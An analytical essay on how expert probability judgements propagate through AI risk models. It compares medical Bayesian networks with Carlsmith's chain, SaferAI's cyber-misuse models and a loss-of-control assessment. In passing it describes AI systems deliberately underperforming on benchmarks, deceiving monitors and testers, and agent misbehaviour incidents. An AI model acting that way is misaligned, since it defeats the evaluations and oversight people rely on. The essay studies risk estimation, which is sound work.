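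Multiplying the central values gives a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. The chance that the AI is affordable, has a workable design and has enough access is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20, or 8.5%. Given the design, there is a 47% chance that the AI has conflicting goals and can escape. The chance that somebody then builds it and catastrophe follows is about 40%, mainly because people who see the danger nearly always refuse to build it.

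Pilditch also ran a Monte Carlo simulation around these values, with 10,000 draws for each year. It gave 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100, with a standard deviation of 4.32 points. The 2070 figure rises to 5.32% if someone has built such an AI by then.

### Did the structure change the answer?

Pilditch argued that ignoring structure can lead to wildly overconfident predictions, and it is tempting to conclude that drawing the network cut Carlsmith's 5% to 1.68%. Changing one thing at a time in the central calculation suggests otherwise:

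| Version of the network | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Pilditch's central values | 1.6% |
| Conflicting goals and escape have no shared cause | 1.5% |
| Affordability and design count as one question | 2.4% |
| People want the AI just as much when they can see the danger | 2.9% |
| The AI always has enough access | 7.9% |
| The last three changes together | 22% |

Including the shared cause, which a chain of separate numbers would miss, barely changes the risk. Changing the model's structure so that people can react to danger nearly halves it. But how much they react depends on Pilditch's own figure of 1%, and a company that expects a rival to build the system anyway might be less cautious.

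The 20% for access has the largest effect. Pilditch added this input and described it as needing more research. The network also multiplies by 65% twice. Carlsmith's 65% already covered both whether people could build the AI and whether they could afford to, so the network probably double-counts some of the doubt.

One of the borrowed numbers, Carlsmith's 95%, also changed meaning. It was the chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe. In the network, it became the chance that an AI with the motive, means and opportunity would cause one. Carlsmith covered that step with other premises, including the 40% for disempowerment. The 20% for access partly overlaps with those premises, so the two models don't correspond step by step, and comparing their totals is weak evidence about the effect of structure alone.

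The published margin covers uncertainty about the inputs' values within the ranges Pilditch chose, but not about whether each input belongs in the network. Removing the input for access moves the result far outside that margin. Pilditch later noted that some inputs had probably risen since the network was built, because language models had improved quickly. The amended version keeps only the estimates that assume somebody has built the AI.

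### Extracting networks from texts

Carlsmith spent months on his chain, and many other writers on AI risk make arguments that nobody has turned into a model. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* introduces AMTAIR, a project that aims to use language models to convert such arguments into Bayesian networks. The software would identify an author's claims, work out which ones support which, and turn them into the network's variables, arrows and probabilities. This is meant to make it easier to compare experts' views and to see how a proposed policy would change each expert's conclusion.

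The software can only extract what the author put into the text. An author may write "likely" or "hard to avoid" without giving a number, and someone then has to decide what probability the phrase means. Even the Dutch oncologists, who could explain their answers in person, used "improbable" differently from the printed scale. An extracted network could easily look like an expert's opinion even if the language model supplied half its numbers.

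Copied probabilities also need checking. The thesis chapter lists six premises for Carlsmith's argument, taken from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project's version, with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These aren't the numbers in his report, and they multiply to 6.4%, although the chapter gives the total as 5%. The list is background to the project, not a test of its software, but it shows how a number can change as people copy it. Storing the source sentence for each probability and recalculating the total would be a simple safeguard.

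### Asking for the answer directly

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that did not use a chain. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming practical, cost-effective precautions.

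The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes was about 17% without the extra precautions and 9% with them. Both figures are much higher than Carlsmith's 5% and are for a much nearer date, but they use a far lower threshold for catastrophe, one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A disaster that cost less than Hurricane Katrina could qualify. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

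The answer format may also have raised the experts' estimates. They gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with precautions. That included the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others. People who have to divide points among five boxes may put a few in each, just as the oncologists spaced their marks evenly along a single line.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They add that the lack of past cases makes estimates for misaligned AI especially hard to calibrate, and they describe the averages as summarizing beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

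As with the epidemic forecasts, the final number doesn't show why the experts disagreed. Some wrote that current AI has no goals of its own, while others expected that a failure could quickly become catastrophic. Carlsmith's chain would have shown which premises they disagreed on. The researchers considered splitting the risks more finely, but decided that three rounds of questions were already a heavy burden.

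The gap between groups of forecasters can be larger than any effect of the method. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together on forecasts. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

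*Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes another method the institute has tried, which falls between a chain and a direct question. The institute asked experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then how that would change if some earlier event happened. Their initial estimate was 17%. They thought there was a 54% chance of a warning shot by 2050 in which an AI system sought power. If it happened, they would raise their estimate to 23.4%, and if it didn't, they would lower it to 10.5%. The weighted average of those two figures is 17.5%, so the answers are roughly consistent. Anyone can compare the 54% forecast with events in 2050, 50 years before the date in the main forecast.

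## Where would expert judgement dominate or distort an AI risk estimate?

Diagnostic networks can tolerate rough probabilities because a patient's many findings, taken together, usually point strongly to one disease. AI risk models seldom have any findings to enter. They multiply a series of estimates to predict something that hasn't happened, so an error in any one estimate carries through to the result.

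### How an error travels along a chain

In a product, a percentage error in one step passes in full to the total. If an expert says 60% for a step whose true chance is 50%, that step is a fifth too high, and so is the total, however many other steps there are. An expert who leans the same way on every step does much more damage. This is the result with six steps that must all succeed:

| Chance of each step | Chance that all six succeed |
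|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |

Few experts could say with confidence whether an untried step has a 40% or a 60% chance of success, but if a model multiplies six such steps, using 60% instead of 40% raises the total probability by a factor of about 11.

Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, the online copy of a 1980s paper, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The paper describes a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees, with probabilities from one plant pathologist. In one chain, late pruning leads to late growth, which leads to cold stress. Henrion took the difference between the effect's probability with the cause and without it. Multiplying an error in the cause's probability by this difference gives the resulting error in the effect's probability. The difference is less than 1 for any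 uncertain link, so the error shrinks at each one.

Both results are correct, because Henrion measured error in percentage points. In the six-step chain, overestimating one step as 60% instead of 50% raises the total from 1.56% to 1.88%. That is an error of only a third of a percentage point, but it makes the total a fifth too high. An apple grower deciding whether to spray can ignore a third of a point. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, though, the expected loss is $4 billion if all six steps are 40% and $47 billion if they are all 60%.

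This is partly why diagnosis looked so robust in 1996. If a network gives a disease a probability of 4.7% when the right figure is 0.4%, the doctor will look for another disease either way, and the score Henrion and colleagues used would hardly change.

Percentage errors in a cause's probability also shrink when the effect can happen without the cause. Suppose an effect has a 50% chance with the cause and a 10% chance without it. Doubling the probability of the cause from 20% to 40% raises the effect's from 18% to 26%, an increase of only 44%. Errors don't shrink this way in the attack models, because they treat every step as necessary and so set the chance of success to zero if any step fails.

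Chan and Darwiche proved that an error in one input can change the odds of the conclusion by at most the same factor as it changes the odds of that input. In an AI risk estimate that multiplies a chain of improbable steps, an error can have nearly the largest effect this limit allows. Entering 10% instead of 5% for one step multiplies that step's odds by 2.1 and doubles the final probability. Six such errors would make the final probability 64 times too high.

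### Errors that several steps share

Suppose a risk model multiplies an expert's probabilities for several steps, and each probability is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.25. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel. The product is then typically off by a factor of 1.25² (about 1.6) for four steps and 1.25³ (about 2) for nine, with the exponent growing as the square root of the number of steps. If all the errors go the same way, the product of nine steps is off by a factor of 1.25⁹ (about 7.5).

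| Steps | Typical error in the total, unrelated errors | Error in the total, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 4 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 9 | 2.0 times | 7.5 times |
| 16 | 2.4 times | 36 times |

Jackson and colleagues, reporting in 2026 on a workshop with 22 experts, say that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so experts who underrate the system on one step will probably underrate it on the other. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work because each pair of inputs may need its own estimate, and five inputs have ten pairs while ten inputs have 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical reason to keep models small.

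Errors also come from the evidence that experts use. SaferAI's nine models all rely on scores from two benchmarks. If the testers got less out of an AI system than a criminal could, or if the system deliberately underperformed, every estimate that depends on those scores will be too low. SaferAI's team expects that uncertainty about this would outweigh every other input if a model included it. Another source of error is that a single language model played all five of the simulated experts behind most of the team's estimates, so adding more of them would not average out a mistake that the language model makes every time.

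SaferAI's simulation keeps some of the connections between steps, because each draw takes all its values from one expert, so an optimist's estimates are used at every step. But within a draw, it samples each step's value independently. Suppose an expert gave wide ranges for nine steps because of a single doubt about how well companies defend themselves. The expert would be wrong in the same direction on all nine, but in the simulation the nine errors would mostly cancel.

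When a nuclear plant has two identical valves, engineers estimate both failure rates from the same records, so if one estimate is too low, the other is too. They call this the "state-of-knowledge correlation", and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, covers it in its guidance on uncertainty.

Ignoring the correlation makes the average too low as well as the interval too narrow. Deng (2018), in a talk on nuclear risk, notes that if the analyst leaves this correlation out, a simulation gives about the same average as a simple calculation with average inputs. In the six-step chain, if each step's chance is equally likely to be 40% or 60% and the doubts about the steps are unrelated, the average total is 1.6%, the same as for six steps of 50%. If one doubt covers all six steps, so that all are 40% or all are 60%, the average is halfway between 0.4% and 4.7%, or 2.5%.

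### A very narrow interval

A risk assessment posted in June 2026 puts the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. Carlsmith's reviewers answered a similar question with estimates that differed by a factor of several million.

The model has six threats, such as an AI that improves itself or one that deceives its makers, and two or three barriers against each. It multiplies the chance that a threat arises by the chance that each of its barriers fails, then adds the six results. A deceptive AI has a 20% chance of arising, and the barriers against it are training the AI to accept correction (60% chance of failure), monitoring (50%) and alignment techniques (45%), so this threat adds 2.7% to the total.

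That makes 23 inputs, all taken from published opinions or inferred from them. The 60% chance that containment fails, for example, rests partly on accounts of role-playing games in which a person playing an AI talked a guard into letting it out. Each input has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and all 23 were drawn independently in each of 1,000 runs. Each threat's contribution typically varies by about a fifth from run to run, but the six contributions vary independently, so their variations partly cancel and the total varies by less than a tenth.

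The authors took the narrow interval as a sign of consistent results. The same ranges give very different intervals if the inputs move together. The last two rows here follow from the ranges in the assessment's appendix:

| How the inputs vary | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| All 23 independently, 90% interval (published) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| The six threats together, from lowest to highest (published) | 8.2% to 17.9% |
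| All 23 together, 90% interval | 6.4% to 23.5% |
| All 23 together, from lowest to highest | 4.3% to 30% |

The inputs probably aren't perfectly correlated, so the right interval lies between the published one and the 6.4% to 23.5% interval. But there are good reasons to expect a lot of shared error. The paper's notes cite Carlsmith's 2021 report for 11 of the 23 inputs. The same alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the threats, but the model draws their effectiveness separately for each threat, so in a single run they can work well against deception and badly against self-improvement. The paper also reports that its result agrees with experts' estimates, but this is weak support because many of the inputs came from the same experts.

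The barriers may also fail together, even if the experts' estimates are accurate. An AI that can deceive its monitors can probably deceive its testers too. If the deceptive AI's three barriers are independent, they all fail 13.5% of the time. If anything that defeats the strongest barrier also defeats the other two, they all fail 45% of the time. Making the same assumption for every threat raises the total from about 12% to 38%, with every expert's best guess unchanged. If no threat's barriers ever all fail at once, the total is zero.

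A Sandia National Laboratories report by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) reviews methods for calculating limits on a risk when nobody knows how its inputs depend on one another. Limits of 0 and 38% are too far apart to serve as an estimate, but they show that the published 12.8% depends as much on the assumption of independence as on the experts' judgements. The estimate's authors acknowledge that this assumption may understate the risk.

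The assessment also misinterprets its severity score, which its formula has already multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. It presents the score of 1.85, on a scale of 1 to 10, as the expected severity if people lose control, and concludes that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. Without the 12.8% factor, the figures in the appendix come to about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds six kinds of harm together.

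### When a guessed maximum sets the average

The number of attackers and the damage they do have no fixed upper limit. For these quantities, SaferAI's models use the PERT formula, which gives the highest value a weight of one sixth in the average. Suppose an expert puts the lowest plausible value at 1 and the most likely at 2. Raising the highest value from 100 to 1,000 then raises the average from 18 to 168. The 1,000 accounts for 99% of the higher average, even though the expert may have thought hard about the 2 and chosen 1,000 because it was a round number.

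The curve also distorts what the expert meant. Someone who says "about 2, but conceivably 1,000" probably means a small chance of a very large number. The PERT curve for those values puts more than 99% of the probability above 2, and half of it above about 130. A triangular curve, the kind used in the loss-of-control assessment, would have an average of 334.

PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, lists "hyper precision" as a typical pitfall of Monte Carlo analysis. The input curves are often educated guesses, and analysts usually don't know their shapes well, so PBL warns against reading too much into the exact shape of the result.

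Damage is especially hard to estimate because rare events can account for most of it. Suppose that 999 attacks out of 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is $11 million, but an expert who knows of 100 attacks has a 90% chance of never having come across the expensive one. That expert could estimate $1 million, with a narrow range, and be too low by a factor of 11. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* identifies damage per attack as likely to follow this pattern. Its team asked experts for their uncertainty about the average, which is a poor way to learn about extreme cases, and recommends modelling those cases separately.

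### Ranges that nothing corrects

When the London cardiologists gave a range that was too narrow, data on the next year's babies could reveal the error. Most AI risk models use an expert's range as given. Suppose an expert's ranges imply that each of nine steps could be wrong by a factor of 1.25, but the expert's knowledge justifies only a factor of 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, the total would typically be wrong by a factor of 3.4 rather than the 2 that the ranges imply. If the errors are shared, the factor would be 38 instead of 7.5. Nobody would discover that the ranges were too narrow, because the event at the end of the chain hasn't happened.

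Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a risk model without checking it against the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

Even where there is plenty of data on outcomes, as with ordinary cybercrime, the data is getting harder to use. To measure uplift, researchers must compare attacks that use AI with attacks that don't, and attacks without AI will become rarer as criminals use it routinely. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only through experiments with recruited participants.

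### Routes that nobody listed

Leaving a route to disaster out of a model has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The London cardiologists wrote their zeros down, so the team could count the 74 that were wrong, but an omitted route leaves no entry to check. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls doubt about what a model leaves out "completeness uncertainty" and separates it from doubt about input values and doubt about the model's form. A Monte Carlo simulation covers only doubt about input values and, as PBL warns, takes the model's structure and boundaries as given.

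SaferAI's team counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and modelled nine scenarios. Many of the other combinations are unrealistic or nearly the same as one of the nine, but the team says covering more of the total risk would take many more models.

Small omissions from a model can add up. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1% a year for some disaster, and a model has four scenarios with a 0.2% chance each. The total of 0.8% is under the limit, but ten missing scenarios of 0.05% each would bring it to 1.3%. Workshop participants thought many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound can still help people compare safeguards, but it can't show that a risk is below a limit.

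Medical networks deal with unlisted causes by adding a leak probability. Henrion recommended one for the apple trees on the grounds that no network is ever complete. SaferAI's team left it out of its rule for alternative routes to keep the models simple. How much this matters depends on the size of the listed routes:

| Listed routes | Without a leak | With a leak of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 44% | 50% |
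| 2% and 1% | 3% | 13% |

The leak hardly affects the probability of a common event but quadruples that of the rare one, and disasters are rare. Someone has to estimate the leak, however, and an expert can't easily say how likely an event is to happen in a way nobody has thought of.

AI may also make new kinds of attack possible. SaferAI's team gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. No such attackers or attempts exist today, so the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The modeller has to invent an absolute number, which is much harder to justify than a change to a known one.

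### Attackers who choose

The random errors in the 1996 experiment partly cancelled out because diseases, unlike attackers, don't seek out the weak spots in a network. Suppose a company has five ways in, and experts think an attack on any of them has a 10% chance of success. The true chances are 2%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 23%. The experts are right on average, so an attacker who picked at random would succeed 10% of the time. An attacker who tests the defences first will choose the last way in, which the experts underrated most, and succeed 23% of the time.

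A model that assumes attackers won't change their behaviour makes safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose 70% of attacks use fraudulent emails, 30% use software flaws, and each kind succeeds 10% of the time. If a new filter stops all the emails, the model predicts that successful attacks will fall by 70%. But if every attacker switches to software flaws and succeeds just as often, they won't fall at all. The real effect is probably in between, since switching takes time and skill.

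A cardiologist's figures for a heart defect will still be good in ten years, though some diseases change, as when bacteria become resistant to a drug. Cybercrime changes much faster. SaferAI's team mentions the ransomware group Cl0p, which was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data and now increasingly just steals it. A chain that treats encryption as a necessary step doesn't describe attacks that only steal data.

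Defenders adapt too, which pushes the error the other way. The team didn't model the defenders' response in detail because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Adding that response would be difficult because attack and defence influence each other, and an ordinary Bayesian network can't contain loops. A modeller can get round this by giving the network a separate copy of each variable for each time period, but the experts would then have to supply more probabilities for every copy.

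### Where rough numbers do less harm

Errors in a product often cancel when the question is which of two safeguards is better. Suppose safeguard A halves the chance of one step, and safeguard B cuts the chance of two steps by a fifth each. In the six-step chain, the risks are:

| Chance of each step | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.41% | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| 50% | 1.56% | 0.78% | 1.00% |
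| 60% | 4.67% | 2.33% | 2.99% |

A is better in every row, although the totals differ by a factor of 11. The number of attackers and the damage they do don't affect the ranking either, provided that neither safeguard changes them. The experts only need to be roughly right about what the safeguards do, because A remains better as long as it cuts its step by more than 36%.

The yearly damage no longer cancels out when A's benefit is compared with its cost. If A costs $30 million a year and halves the damage, it is worth buying when the yearly damage is $100 million but not when it is $40 million. An expert panel that can't tell which of these figures is closer to the truth can still say that A is better than B, but not whether A is worth buying.

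Jackson and colleagues similarly think that agreement between models on how to rank possible measures may matter more for decisions than accuracy. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage and still put three measures in the same order. This is a fair argument if the models are independent, but two models that took their inputs from the same experts could agree on an order because they share a mistake.

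Rankings can also reflect choices the modeller made before asking any expert. The loss-of-control assessment ranks groups of barriers by how much the total changes when the barriers become stronger or weaker. Alignment techniques rank first, changing the total by 10.5% in either direction, and access controls rank last, at about 4%. Both groups have the same failure rate and range, but alignment techniques rank higher because the assessment lists them against three threats and access controls against only one. It also lists limits on computing power against three threats, but leaves them out of the comparison. Based on the appendix's figures, they would have ranked first, with an effect of about 11.5%.

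Finding bottlenecks requires the least precision from expert estimates. If a step in a chain has a 10% chance of success, an AI system that made it certain would multiply the chain's overall probability by ten, while making an 80% step certain would multiply it by only 1.25. Even if the experts were wrong by a factor of two about either step, the 10% step would still be where AI could raise the overall probability most. A modeller can use the same reasoning to decide which estimates deserve more of the experts' time, since low probabilities have the most room to be too low.

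This doesn't always produce a clear target. SaferAI's team found that the four risk factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total. Knowing the exact number of attackers, for example, would still leave most of that uncertainty.

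## Which medical methods can AI risk modellers use?

AI risk modellers can use the medical methods that need only experts and well-written questions. Other methods need a steady supply of patients whose diagnoses the network's builders eventually learn, and AI risk modellers have to find a substitute for those patients.

### One case per question

The Dutch oncologists answered quickly once each question described a single patient, partly because the descriptions reminded them of people they had treated. Describing a single case helps less in AI risk modelling, because security experts have seen many break-ins but few where anyone knew exactly what the attackers' AI could do.

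A specific question also leaves less room for misunderstanding, and this benefit applies fully to AI risk models. A question for a ransomware model might describe a group of ten people who have broken into the network of an accountancy firm with 150 employees and taken over an administrator's account. Nobody watches the network at night, and the group has an AI that can solve a listed set of tasks. The expert would then estimate how likely the group is to delete the firm's backups before anyone notices. This wording makes clear that every earlier step succeeded, whereas SaferAI's questions left that open. The interviewer should add, as the Dutch team did with its pig expert, that anything the question doesn't mention is unknown.

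One firm can't represent all of them, though. The group might succeed 70% of the time at this firm and 10% of the time at a better defended one. If a quarter of firms are like the first and the rest are like the second, the model should use the average, 25%. An expert asked about a "typical" firm might give any of the three figures, so the modeller needs success estimates for a few kinds of firm and an estimate of how common each kind is.

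The descriptions should also be plain. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that people tend to overestimate the probability of events that are vivid, recent or widely publicised, so a question that resembles a famous attack will probably get answers that are too high.

### All the capability levels on one page

Some of the answers SaferAI collected stayed the same or fell as the imagined AI improved. Putting all five levels of AI ability on one page, as the Dutch team did with related probabilities, would make such answers easy to spot.

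A trend can rule out falling estimates altogether. The expert gives the baseline and then says, for each level, what share of the remaining failures the better AI would turn into successes. With invented figures, it works like this:

| AI ability | Share of failures turned into successes | Chance that the step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | – | 30% |
| Level 1 | 10% | 37% |
| Level 2 | 0% | 37% |
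| Level 3 | 20% | 50% |
| Level 4 | 10% | 55% |
| Level 5 | 25% | 66% |

The chance can stay the same or rise to at most 100%, but it cannot fall. For the number of attackers, the expert would give a multiplier of at least 1.

This is right only if attackers can ignore an AI that doesn't help them and the question holds defences fixed. Better AI may help defenders more than attackers, in which case the risk would fall. The modeller should then give defences a separate variable, so that experts don't have to subtract the effect of defences in their heads.

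A trend also guarantees only the direction, and most of the oncologists' trends that the Dutch team could check didn't fit the patient records. An easy safeguard is to ask for the top level again later, as a separate question, and see whether the answer is near 66%.

### No zeros, and a scale for small probabilities

Banning zero probabilities does no harm, except where a zero follows from a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a probability of only 2.3% to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Anyone who had rounded that to zero would have ruled out something that happened three years later.

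Replacing a zero with one tiny value rather than another made little difference in Onisko and Druzdzel's medical networks, probably because a patient's findings could still raise the probability if that value was too low. A forward chain has no such findings, so using 0.1% instead of 0.01% for one step makes the final risk ten times higher. AI modellers therefore need to estimate these small probabilities, whereas medical modellers could use any small number.

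Experts can't accurately mark very small probabilities on the Dutch scale, because it has almost no room near zero. On a 10 cm logarithmic line from certainty to one in a million, each tenfold step takes up 1.7 cm, so misplacing a mark by 2 mm changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.3 anywhere on the line.

Renooij objected that people don't naturally think in logarithmic steps, so the line needs familiar reference points. Coin tosses would work, since the chance of seven heads in a row is 1 in 128, of ten about 1 in 1,000 and of twenty about 1 in a million. But experts may be drawn to the printed numbers when marking the line, and on this scale moving to the nearest one could change an answer severalfold. To check for this, a modeller could give different experts different reference points and compare their answers. It would also make sense to try the scale first on rare events with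 known frequencies, because the Dutch tests didn't cover probabilities this small.

### Rough numbers first

A method that suits AI risk well is to collect rough values, find the ones that matter and spend the remaining effort on those. It needs a model that a computer can rerun and a range for every input, and SaferAI's models have both. When a model multiplies its factors, the calculation is simple because each factor matters in proportion to the ratio of its highest value to its lowest.

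| Factor | Range | Highest divided by lowest | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5 to 50 | 10 | 60% |
| Chance of success | 3% to 12% | 4 | 22% |
| Attempts per attacker | 100 to 300 | 3 | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million to $1 million | 2 | 5% |

The last column treats the factors as independent and measures uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. With these invented ranges, an extra day with the experts would be best used to refine the estimate of the number of attackers. SaferAI's real factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so choosing which factor to refine would help less there. The team could still have saved time by asking for rough answers to every question before starting a study that took weeks or months.

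The next step in the Dutch plan was to check whether a better source existed for each important number. In AI, the best candidate is often an experiment. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking one part of a risk model at a time with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices. To test the model as well as improve it, the modeller should write down its estimate for that part before seeing the trial's result, then add the result to the model.

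They also suggest checking whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. This shows where to spend effort, though a model can pass the check and still be wrong about the risk.

### Adding real incidents to an expert's range

The London team represented each range as a number of imaginary babies, then added the real babies to that number. AI modellers can do the same arithmetic, and Touzet and colleagues recommend updating expert estimates with new evidence in this general way. But the arithmetic requires the total number of cases, and the London team knew how many babies had arrived, including those without the finding.

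Fortune reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Suppose that, before seeing this, an expert had said that an incident serious enough to publish happens once in a million agent tasks, with a range from 0.5 to 1.5 in a million. By the London formula, this range is worth 4 million imaginary tasks, four of which went wrong. With the 19 real incidents there are 23, and the new estimate is 23 divided by 4 million plus the number of real tasks. The count of incidents doesn't supply that number, so the table tries four possibilities:

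| Real tasks | Incidents per million real tasks | Updated estimate per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 19 | 4.6 |
| 10 million | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 million | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 0.019 | 0.023 |

The same 19 incidents can make the expert's estimate nearly five times higher or more than 40 times lower.

More than one of these rows could be right. If agents ran a billion tasks but only one in a thousand gave them the access they needed to do harm, the last row would describe all tasks and the first row would describe the risky ones. A modeller can use either row's rate, but must multiply it by a forecast of the number of tasks of the same kind. Applying the first row's rate to all tasks would overstate the number of incidents by a factor of 200.

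The count of 19 incidents is uncertain too, because it includes only those that OpenAI noticed and published. If it leaves out nine out of ten incidents, the real number is 190, and with 100 million tasks the updated estimate rises to 1.9 in a million instead of falling to 0.22. Most of the published cases also came from May or June. If one faulty system caused a dozen of them, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve, and counting them separately makes the estimate seem more certain than it is.

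AI companies could fix some of this, because they hold logs of how people use their systems. Jackson and colleagues list these logs among the sources that could keep risk models up to date. If a company published the number of tasks of each type alongside its incidents, its list of incidents would become something like the London forms. Reports of outside attacks will be harder to use, since the databases often record an incident but not what the AI did, and common trackers of software flaws don't record whether AI helped to find them.

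Old incidents also go out of date as AI systems change. Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that estimates should be updated when the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable system is released, and not only on a fixed schedule. The old cases should then count for less. Suppose the estimate rests on 23 incidents in 104 million tasks, and a new system has 5 incidents in its first 5 million. Pooling all the data gives 0.26 incidents per million tasks. If each old task counts for a tenth of a new one, the result is 0.47. Someone has to choose that weight, but keeping the old cases at full weight is a worse choice.

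Another problem is that this arithmetic assumes each case is independent of earlier ones, but attacks are not. Touzet and colleagues point out that criminals learn from a hundred failed phishing attempts what to try next, so a record of failures can make the next attack look less likely to succeed than it is.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The London team learned which cardiologists' estimates to trust by comparing them with counts from real cases in babies. Nobody can check estimates of a catastrophe's probability this way, but a modeller can test the experts on other questions from their field. The best-developed version of this approach is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the late 1980s. Experts answer the study's questions along with some "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

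For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The method calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least as badly by chance. Such an expert would have three or more of ten true answers fall outside the ranges about 7% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time. The full score also depends on which side of the middle value the answers fall. A separate score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight in the combined answer, and experts below a cut-off get no weight.

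Fewer than a third of the experts across 33 studies were accurate by this test, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. There is good evidence that skill on some seed questions predicts skill on others. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each of 49 studies and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equal-weight one in 42 studies. They also shuffled answers at random between the experts on each panel. Skill varied far more between the real experts than between the shuffled ones, so the differences weren't just luck.

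But the held-out questions were still seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions a study is really about, which is why they need experts. They also review earlier tests with conflicting results. In one, weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

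Combining experts' full ranges instead of averaging their best guesses may improve accuracy more than scoring the experts does. Cooke and colleagues found that the plain average of the best guesses was 1.65 times as far from the truth as the weighted combination, and 1.46 times as far as an equal-weight combination of the full ranges, which needs no seed questions. In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of the best guesses was 533. Combining the full ranges gave a middle value close to 200, with or without weights. SaferAI already collects ranges, so it can benefit from this now.

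Seed questions for a ransomware model are easy to think of. An expert could predict the median payment in a security firm's next quarterly report, or the share of victims in a forthcoming survey who recovered their files from backups. For loss of control, the closest answerable questions are about test scores and laboratory experiments, which are very different from the question of whether people could regain control of an AI.

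The number of questions needed is a more practical obstacle. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's view that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. At three minutes each, these would take an expert about 77 hours.

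Related seed questions give less information about an expert's calibration than the same number of unrelated ones. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering seed questions that shared a common cause. The calibration score wrongly rejected about 4% of these experts when the 20 questions were unrelated and 25% when they were strongly related. In three real studies about conflict and the economy, 18 to 21 questions gave about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

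The answers to seed questions about AI are likely to be strongly correlated, because progress in one area tends to come with progress in others. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the actual results on three AI benchmarks, and 2.3% to the Olympiad result. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four was about 1 in 32,000, which would be strong evidence that the forecasters were poorly calibrated. If all four happened because AI improved faster than expected, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%. The forecasts would still have been badly wrong, but that would be much closer to one mistake than to four.

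Calleo's correction didn't improve the combined forecasts in his simulations, since the old score still tended to rank the better experts higher. So a modeller can use seed questions to choose weights without worrying much about whether the questions are related to each other, but shouldn't tell an expert that they are badly calibrated based on a dozen questions about AI progress.

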